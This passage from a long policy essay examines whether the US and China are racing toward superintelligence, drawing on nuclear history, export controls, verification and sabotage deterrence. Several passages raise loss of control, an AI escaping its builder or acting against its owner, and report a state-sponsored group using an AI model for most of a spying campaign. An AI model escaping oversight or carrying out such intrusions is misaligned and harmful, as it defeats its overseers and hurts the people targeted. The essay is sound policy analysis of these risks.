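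President Trump has cited America's lead over China as a reason not to regulate those companies. In May 2026 he postponed an order to set up a voluntary review of advanced models, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Ferguson cites a Politico report that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had opposed the order, so China may not have been the only reason. On 2 June Trump signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release. When calls for a slowdown grew in September, he answered "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and, as Rendall and colleagues report, insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. Compton was much less confident in 1942, when he warned that German bombs might fall within a year.

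### What Chinese officials and companies say

In a 2017 plan, China's government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using the technology, and aims for AI devices and agents to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Neither plan makes superintelligence a target.

Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. He called for self-reliance in chips and software, and for AI that is safe and controllable. During his visit to Washington in September 2026, he again said AI must develop under human control. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump, by contrast, has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

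Xi gives up little by making such statements. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants international rules because it is behind in advanced models and in the chips to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They also expect China to cheat. Their first point is plausible, and it fits the Soviet proposal of 1946, which would have required the United States to destroy its bombs first. But a government can want to slow a rival and also sincerely worry about losing control. Xi's public statements can't show how much weight he gives to each.

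Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than those in the official plans. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a beginning and superintelligence as the final goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also made AGI his company's aim. Large Chinese companies can't openly defy the Communist Party for long, so the government presumably doesn't object to these goals, but that doesn't mean it has ordered the companies to reach them before the Americans.

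### Signs of a state race

The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US GDP in 1944. The same share today would be about $125 billion a year (own calculation), and no public federal programme to build AGI comes near that. The money for AGI is overwhelmingly private. Ferguson mentions capital spending of up to $9 trillion over five years, limited by what investors will finance. Trump announced the $500 billion Stargate project at the White House in January 2025, but it is a partnership of companies, and Dodge and Hochberg note that it has spent much more slowly than promised. The federal centre that tests advanced models has a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson says is less than a top company pays one senior researcher.

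The Chinese state is more directly involved. It set up a chip fund of 344 billion yuan in 2024 and a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan in January 2025. Even if both funds spent all their money in a single year, they would spend only about 0.3% of Chinese GDP (own calculation). Total state support is higher because local governments and state banks also contribute. But Alibaba alone plans to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years, more than six times the national AI fund.

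Neither country keeps its AI secret the way governments kept the bomb secret. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 for anyone to download, and within weeks Nvidia and Microsoft were offering it to their own customers. The Chinese government would hardly have allowed this if it had expected R1 to help it dominate the United States. American companies sell access to their models around the world. OpenAI formally excludes China, but customers there have reached its models through Microsoft's cloud service. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, after the model found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, but the company made that decision itself.

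There is more evidence of control over researchers, especially in China. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. That December, Reuters described a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen where engineers, some of them using false names, had built a prototype of the machine needed to print the most advanced chips. People involved called it China's Manhattan Project. This looks more like a state race than anything else made public so far. But the engineers were trying to make chips that China cannot buy abroad, and a government might want those for its economy and ordinary weapons even if it were not pursuing superintelligence.

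The American government has fairly clearly put speed ahead of safety. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI, and to stop states from passing laws that hinder "global AI dominance". China, by contrast, requires companies to register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public, although the authorities worry mainly about political content. These rules don't prove that China would slow down for safety, but a government that thought a few months' delay could be fatal probably wouldn't impose them.

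### The sale of advanced chips

American export controls are the best evidence that the US government wants to hold China back. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The next month the government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. American chip companies lost sales, so profit does not explain the policy.

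The Trump administration has been much less consistent. In May 2025 it cancelled a Biden rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation". In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful but not top-of-the-range AI chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture. A government that thought these chips might help China dominate it would be unlikely to allow their sale to China.

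Officials who favour sales reply that Chinese companies that depend on American chips will be slower to develop their own. This argument is also about power, so the sales do not prove that the administration is interested only in money. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the H200 remains the most advanced chip China may buy.

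China has ordered few of these chips. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, thinks this is because the Chinese are trying to build their own chip industry, in which they are "probably many years behind". A state trying to reach superintelligence first would want the best available chips immediately. China seems to be accepting slower progress now so that Washington can't cut it off later, which could be sensible in a very long race but not in a short one.

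### Is the race an American story?

Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The most dangerous fiction* (2026) that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His claim is only about that race, and China can compete hard in chips, robots and chatbots without seeking world dominance through superintelligence.

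Another paper, *When the chips are down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, treats technology companies as "power brokers" in the supposed race. Rendall and colleagues draw on it when they argue that much of the lobbying comes from the industry. They think some of those who tell the story of a race probably believe it, while others may be inflating the threat. OpenAI has argued that rules on copyrighted material would damage America's prospects against China. A political group that has raised more than $125 million, with support from an OpenAI co-founder and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warns that AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The American Air Force had a similar interest in its high estimates of Soviet missiles.

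An interested party can still be right. There are several reasons to doubt that the race is only an American invention:

- Chinese companies do talk about superintelligence, and Beijing has made AI leadership a national goal since before most American politicians had heard of AGI.
- The Shenzhen laboratory shows that China can keep a large technical project quiet for years. A secret AGI project is therefore possible, although it would need huge numbers of chips, which are hard to hide.
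- Chinese organisations go to great lengths to get American technology. A Reuters review of public tender documents found at least eleven that were looking for restricted chips through cloud services.
- Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to carry out 80 to 90% of a spying campaign against about 30 targets. Around four of the break-ins succeeded.

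These facts show that China is a determined competitor that spies and wants to catch up, but not that its government expects superintelligence soon or is organising the economy to build it first. On present evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore seems right about that specific claim. But American analysts misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by almost four years, so the lack of public evidence should not make anyone very sure.

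China's fear of the United States is easier to document. An American official said publicly that the United States was aiming for the largest possible lead, and the White House has since written of "global AI dominance". Chinese leaders could conclude from such statements that the United States wants to keep China behind, even if they don't believe in superintelligence.

### The case for competing hard

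Graham Allison, the Harvard political scientist known for his work on wars between rising and ruling powers, expects AI to be at the front of the "fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen". He thinks the United States can win. On this view, it hardly matters whether Beijing has a plan for superintelligence, because AI will affect economic growth, intelligence and weapons, and a great power that falls far behind will be weaker in all three. Allison still sees room for negotiation, and in 2023 he and Henry Kissinger called for AI arms control between the two countries.

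Dodge and Hochberg reject arms control. They argue that the American legal system would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies could ignore it. They also argue that inspectors could not check compliance, because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. They want the United States instead to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, and to go "as quickly as possible" itself.

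Dodge and Hochberg are right that nobody can count AI models as governments counted missile silos by satellite, but their own policy depends on tracing chips and the machines that make them. If the United States can track that equipment well enough to deny it to China, inspectors might be able to use the same tracking to check limits on the largest AI projects. Blocking a sale is easier, though, than finding out what a Chinese data centre is doing. Dodge and Hochberg concede that export controls leak, citing three men whom Singapore charged with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips.

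They also leave out how China would respond. They cite estimates that the American hold over key technologies will last five to ten years, and think good policy could make it last ten. Being denied these technologies for ten years would give China a strong reason to build everything itself, and it has already started. Denial may still be worthwhile if AI becomes decisive within the decade. If it doesn't, the United States could end up with a rival that is more hostile and less dependent on it.

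### Talks and discoveries in late 2026

The two governments have kept talking while they compete. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Bessent said they could discuss AI safety because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the leader pauses while the laggard races, whereas the United States refuses to slow down and China asks for rules.

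On 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept export controls out of the talks. When Xi visited Washington days later, the governments agreed to set up a channel for such warnings and hold a regular dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, found no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

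On 19 November in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In 2024, Biden and Xi had made a similar commitment about the use of nuclear weapons. The new agreement requires little trust, since a government that wants to control its own forces loses little by keeping humans in charge. It doesn't limit how powerful the AI becomes. Trump opposed global AI regulation at the same meetings, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) suggests that Beijing wants stable relations so that it can head off new export controls and gain time.

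On 30 November, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on countries to agree that humans must always control AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Trump's position in Shenzhen makes American support doubtful for now. Congress may be more willing to regulate, since Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January. Candidates of both parties campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters who care about these issues may slow the industry whatever China does, though Trump can veto new laws.

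On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods. They say the public faces no immediate threat and the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. A government that alone knew how to exploit such weaknesses might be able to read other states' messages. Britain read German messages during the Second World War and kept its success secret for decades. A government racing for an advantage over China would have had good reason to keep this discovery secret too, but the companies publicly warned everyone, including Beijing, to change their systems.

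Chinese officials may not find this very reassuring. They can't tell what Washington learned before the announcement or whether it is using that knowledge. They also have a strong reason to look for such weaknesses now that they know they exist, much as every government knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work. It is too early to know how they will respond.

### How much does fear explain?

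Profit, growth and fear of a rival often lead to the same policy. A government that wants a rich AI industry will avoid strict rules, and so will one that is afraid of China. The useful cases are those where the motives point in different directions:

| Decision | What profit or growth favours | What fear of domination favours | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip sales to China | Selling the best chips | Selling none | Washington allows the H200 but not better chips |
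| Chinese purchases of the H200 | Buying | Buying, if the race is short | Few orders |
| Release of Chinese models | Openness, to win users | Secrecy | DeepSeek and others released theirs |
| American state funding for AGI | Leaving it to investors | A state programme | Investors pay |

Fear of China's growing power best explains American export controls and military strategy. Profit and growth better explain who pays for the largest models and why Nvidia is allowed to sell the H200 to China. Both fear and profit probably contribute to light regulation, and companies have an incentive to mention China when they ask for it. Fear of depending on American technology explains much of China's behavior, including the secret laboratory and the missing chip orders.

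The American government is racing in a limited sense, since it has put its lead over China ahead of safety rules and agreements. But neither government is behaving as the United States did in 1942 or the Soviet Union did after Hiroshima, and there is little sign that either country's leaders expect the other to gain a decisive advantage soon. They may have considered Aschenbrenner's argument and rejected it, or they may not yet take superintelligence seriously. The second possibility is more worrying, because Stalin also kept his bomb project small until he saw what the weapon could do.

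## Which nuclear findings carry over to advanced AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics point out that AI is software, that private companies build it, and that it changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. The review defends the comparison as a source of concepts, a warning against policies that failed, and a way to make bold proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to look to nuclear history for ideas, but they aren't enough to predict how states will compete over AI. If states held back because they could retaliate, or because they could see what a rival was building, we should expect the same restraint with AI only where those conditions still hold.

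### Would nuclear retaliation still protect a state?

The superpowers could accept limits on missile defences in 1972 because each could still destroy the other's cities. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND essay collection (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AI won't remove this ability to retaliate. To do so, AI would have to make possible either an attack that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

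The attack would require thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work correctly the first time, and nobody could rehearse it. If an attacker had to destroy 300 separate weapons and had a 99% chance of destroying each, it would have about a 5% chance of destroying them all. At 99.9% each, the chance would still be only 74% (own calculations, treating each attempt as independent). A real attacker wouldn't know these percentages. The defender could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose its movements by coin toss, which no attacker, however intelligent, could predict without seeing the coin. Fearon relays a suggestion that missile submarines could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.

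A perfect defence looks even harder to achieve because a nuclear bomb doesn't have to arrive by missile. A state that feared a rival's missile defences could smuggle bombs in along drug-trafficking routes or send them into harbours on underwater drones.

Fearon mostly considers the attack and the shield separately, but they would be more dangerous together. In the example above, an attack with a 99% chance of destroying each weapon would leave three on average. If a shield then had a 90% chance of stopping each surviving weapon, there would be about a 74% chance that none got through (own calculation). A one-in-four chance of losing a city should still deter most governments, though perhaps not one that expected to be destroyed anyway.

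The usual reply is that nobody can foresee what a superintelligence would discover. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster, so that by 2040 the world has gained a century's worth of progress at the old rate. Submarines change much more slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the class is due to serve until late in the century. If sensors improved that quickly, the submarines could become easy to find decades before the navy planned to replace them.

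Pruet and colleagues also listed broken encryption among the discoveries that could upset deterrence. Fearon had suggested protecting military communications with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. The discoveries that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make the encryption look a little less safe. The printed codes should still work if nobody uses one twice, because they contain no pattern for a superintelligence to find. In other contests too, AI may break one protection and the defender may fall back on another, if it has prepared one.

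A superintelligence's unlimited powers are also an odd argument for racing to build one. Fearon points out that if it could do anything physics allows, people could not safely trust even their own leaders with it. The sensible policy would then be to stop such work everywhere, by force if necessary.

A large nuclear power that keeps adapting its forces therefore seems likely to keep its ability to retaliate. A state with few weapons and slow procurement would be less secure, and the argument doesn't apply to states without nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AI could help an early adopter take territory from a non-nuclear opponent. If that began to happen, states that now rely on allies might take a renewed interest in nuclear weapons.

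Fear of a disarming attack could cause a war even if such an attack is impossible. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI will affect stability more than the actual rate of progress. He cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war because its alternatives looked worse, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly if they expected a decisive defeat in AI. The nuclear record supports this worry, since the United States raced against a German bomb and a Soviet missile force that did not exist.

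AI adds new ways for states to misjudge their chances of winning. Rendall and colleagues warn that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its forces, so both sides might expect to win. But leaders who know this could happen may be less willing to attack. Fearon thinks that if both sides doubted their own systems, peace could become slightly more likely.

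### How large and lasting would the advantage be?

The American monopoly of 1945 did not let the United States dominate the Soviet Union, partly because it had few bombs and the monopoly lasted only four years. An AI lead could have both weaknesses. If domination requires a large lead, rivals have several ways to stop the leader from getting one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that rivals could steal a model or train their own on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation that requires only ordinary customer access. If neither worked, they could sabotage the leader's data centres.

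The Manhattan Project had far better security than today's AI companies, and Soviet spies still got its bomb design. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Toby Ord concludes from this that even security as strict as at Los Alamos would leave rival AI teams close behind. But Miles Brundage, who also wrote for the RAND collection, expects that states that steal advanced models will be limited mainly by the computing power they have to run them. If he is right, a country with many more chips would keep an advantage even if a rival stole its models.

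An AI lead also has to be turned into military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think a lead is unlikely to produce military dominance quickly. Military strength depends largely on having enough of the important weapons, such as drones, and these have to be manufactured. Richard Danzig, a former American navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that armed forces that can't absorb AI are like someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

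The main counterargument, from Bostrom, is that a small lead can grow quickly once AI improves itself, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Rivals might then fall behind faster than they could catch up by stealing the leader's technology. Suppose the first generation of a new AI takes 12 months to build and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. After about 23 months, the leader has finished five generations, while a rival that started six months later has finished one. If every generation takes 12 months instead, the leader is never more than one generation ahead (own calculations).

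The first part of this process has begun. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, and Rendall and colleagues think the importance of coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion. They quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreed slowdown. But even if AI does much of the work, each generation may not arrive sooner than the last, because research may get harder as it advances and experiments still need chips. AI's growing share of the work makes an intelligence explosion more plausible than it was a few years ago, but it doesn't show that one will happen.

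Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. Abilities may be more closely linked than Mazarr expects. Pruet and colleagues observe that leading models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together, so the first developer to pass one threshold may be the first to pass many. They also say AI could instead be "spiky", meaning extraordinary at a few things such as cybersecurity.

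The pace of AI progress affects the risk of war as well as racing. Pruet and colleagues consider a country that is permanently behind and must decide whether to attack the leader's AI projects. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the country loses more by attacking than by waiting. If they arrive suddenly and are decisive, attacking looks more attractive. Nuclear weapons were in between, since one test in July 1945 proved that the bomb worked but building a large arsenal took years. A sudden jump in AI that governments could use at once would be a harder case than any in the nuclear record.

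### Could rivals check each other?

The 1972 treaties limited things that satellites could see. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike, and both are so deeply integrated into a country's economy and armed forces that a thorough inspection would expose other secrets. An inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the army, but one who examined an advanced AI model might see its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it. They give the example of a cargo ship with AI navigation that its owner secretly fits with missile launchers. The ship would not need crew quarters, which could otherwise reveal its military use.

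Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose that the leading states and companies form a kind of cartel and agree to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for instance by running it on separate hardware. Missiles and space rockets offer a precedent. The superpowers deployed them in similar ways in the 1960s. Later, the armed forces put missiles in remote underground silos while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground, which made missiles easier to recognise. But the difference arose because each design suited its user, and a state that wanted to hide its military AI would have no such reason to separate it from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe hope that companies would enforce the standards in return for government business and access to markets.

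Brundage would start with computing power. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, large data centres are hard to hide, and a chip can do only so many calculations per second. States could therefore account for how they had used most of their chips, leaving inspectors to worry about the remainder, or "dark compute". Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips. Even if inspectors could account for 99% of them, at least 50,000 would be left (own calculation), which may be enough for a serious secret project.

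These two views conflict less than they seem to. Brundage agrees that outside signs alone probably won't be enough to tell civilian from military computing. But a limit on the largest AI projects wouldn't require telling them apart if it covered both, much as limits on missile launchers applied regardless of each missile's target. Such a limit would also hold back medicine and business, and better algorithms would gradually weaken it. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a fixed limit on computing would allow work that had once needed 27 times as much (own calculation).

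Mauricio Baker has compared AI verification with nuclear arms control in more detail. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Baker thinks verifying AI agreements could become no harder than what nuclear inspectors have handled before, provided governments focus on chips and develop the methods early. The superpowers had satellites that could check compliance before they signed the nuclear treaties. If governments wait to develop verification methods until they want an AI agreement, they may find that nobody can yet verify one.

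### Threatening sabotage, or preparing to ride it out

If neither an agreement nor a race looks safe, a state could threaten its rival's AI projects. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each state would expect its rivals to disable any project that might give it control of the world. Rivals might begin by covertly interfering with a model's training and go on to cyberattacks or physical attacks on data centres. No state would gain by rushing towards superintelligence, because doing so would provoke an attack.

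Mazarr doubts that MAIM's threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and their intelligence might not show when the dangerous moment had come. Mazarr also thinks MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, because it needs both sides to be able to strike first successfully, while nuclear peace depended on neither being able to.

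Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less dismissive. They think sabotage could give safety research more time, but only temporarily, because better chips and algorithms would keep spreading outside the large data centres. If companies became very good at stopping hackers, missiles might be the only threat left. The scheme also works only if governments already believe in it, since a leader who doesn't expect an attack won't be deterred. But a race could lead to nuclear escalation too, and they can't say whether racing or sabotage carries the larger risk.

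Nuclear history gives more reason for doubt. When Israel bombed Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of them could retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the United States or China could if its data centres were openly attacked. A threat of secret sabotage is more believable, but as Mueller observes, a state that expects to stay hidden is hard to deter with threats of retaliation. And if Iraq is any guide, the victim may respond by working harder and hiding its work better.

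RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy draws on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry, and its goal is to avoid disaster whatever happens, rather than to win the race or slow it. A state that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough can wait, much as a state can if it is able to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

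Mazarr proposes something similar and adds pledges by Washington and Beijing not to attack each other's AI projects. Each country would also keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind, a goal that both can achieve at once, unlike being first.

Resilience of this kind fits the nuclear record better than a standing threat of sabotage does, but it is harder to achieve than a nuclear second-strike capability. Submarine designers in the 1960s knew roughly what would be hunting their boats, while a state using Rideout has to prepare for weapons that nobody has invented. Mueller also points out that a state must pay for most defences in advance, that an attacker can pick whatever the state left unprotected, and that private companies may resist the expense. Because Rideout doesn't slow development, it does little about AI that escapes its developer's control.

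### What has no close nuclear parallel

Governments owned the first atomic bombs and employed or directed most of the people who made them. Private companies lead in AI, and they have commercial reasons to hurry whether or not any government fears a rival. Brundage notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow the company to relax its safeguards if others do. In 2023 companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks. Better testing procedures may explain part of the change, but Brundage thinks tighter competition also explains some of it.

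An agreement between Washington and Beijing wouldn't remove this pressure by itself. But the problem is easier than a race between states in one respect, because a government can impose the same rules on every company in its territory, while no authority could do that for the United States and the Soviet Union.

Companies also influence how frightened governments are. They attract investment by describing AI as world-changing, and Mueller warns that the American government has relatively little influence over such expectations, even if it wants to calm them. Chinese leaders hear these descriptions too, but Mueller suggests that they might be content to let American companies go first, then copy the results and put them to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a private laboratory's AGI.

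Restraint requires a larger sacrifice with AI than with nuclear weapons. A country that gave up nuclear weapons could still build power stations and lost little economic growth, whereas one that gave up advanced AI might lose new medicines and a great deal of income. Judging by the nuclear cases would therefore understate the losses from restraint in AI, at least if restraint meant stopping development and not just taking more care.

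The possible loss of control over advanced AI, by contrast, weakens the incentive to race. Nuclear weapons could cause terrible accidents, but they had no aims of their own, and a state that built them first could expect to remain in control of them. Rendall and colleagues see loss of control as the new danger in an AI race, alongside the familiar dangers of being overtaken and of starting a war. A superintelligence that nobody controlled could dominate every state, including the one that won the race.

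This complicates the argument from an intelligence explosion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that an explosion would make a large lead more likely but also leave less time to keep the AI under control, and a state can't use an advantage it doesn't control. If leaders believe the danger of losing control is large, mutual restraint can become stable, as in the payoff models.

The main reason to doubt that the danger will be enough to restrain rivals is Tan's result that, once a race is under way, the risk of a shared catastrophe does nothing to favour waiting. Tan assumes that the leader would dominate the loser in every field, so the loser would have no second strike. Fearon's argument contradicts that assumption. A nuclear power that came second in AI would be poorer and weaker than the winner, but it could still destroy the winner's cities, so it would have much less reason to accept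 a large risk of catastrophe to come first.

The danger can restrain leaders only if they believe in it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that several scholars see no agreement about AI's risks comparable to the response to Hiroshima. An AI disaster might produce such agreement, but Hiroshima also led Stalin to speed up the Soviet bomb program. The effect would depend largely on what the event revealed, since a successful AI weapon would probably make other states hurry, while an AI that acted against its owner might make them stop development.

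### Would moving faster be safer?

Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, with their crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster and more open path would shorten this period. Once AGI existed, it could help leaders predict how a rival would react to a blockade or a threat. Kreps assumes that governments could see roughly how well each other's systems performed and how much computing went into them.

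Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger. Under time pressure, developers skip precautions and armed forces hand more decisions to machines. The result could be a "flash war", named after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated systems respond to each other before any human understands what is happening. The superpowers had years to develop hotlines and other safeguards, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks.

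Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if a race doubles the pace of AI development, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI to make the next one safe. More capable AI will probably help with safety research, as supporters of racing argue, but a given system is equally helpful at either pace, and in a race researchers have less time to use it before something more dangerous replaces it.

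The nuclear record supports Kreps's claims about uncertainty much more than those about speed. Satellite photographs ended American fears of a missile gap, while building American missiles faster did not make Soviet forces any easier to observe. States in an arms race also tend to become more secretive, as Stalin's edict of August 1945 illustrates, so the openness Kreps wants may be easier to achieve in a slower competition.

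Her timetable also matters, because she assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would make the period of uncertainty very long. Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is even roughly right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and rushing through it would gain little.

### Sorting the findings

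| Nuclear finding | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| States may race against a threat that isn't there | Yes | AI is harder to count than missiles |
| Frightened states have other choices besides racing | Yes | They can bargain, build resilience, copy the leader or attempt sabotage |
| A secure second strike makes it safer to wait | In part | It should still deter conquest of a nuclear power, but it can't protect anyone from uncontrolled AI |
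| A lead is hard to turn into domination | In part | Theft and slow manufacturing would limit it; an intelligence explosion might not leave time for either |
| Rivals can limit what they can observe | In part | Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can learn what the chips are doing |
| Domestic interests enlarge a build-up | In part | Companies profit from AI directly and can race without a government |
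| A protector can persuade a state to stop | Not for the two leaders | Neither the United States nor China depends on a stronger ally |
| A state that builds first stays in control of what it built | No | A superintelligence might escape its builder |

Most of the findings that carry over fully are about how governments think, while those that carry over only in part depend on the technology. This is a reason to trust the nuclear record more about the mistakes leaders make than about how an AI race would end.

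Even the reassuring parts of the nuclear record come from a single history that included some luck. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* discusses work by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what stability would look like.
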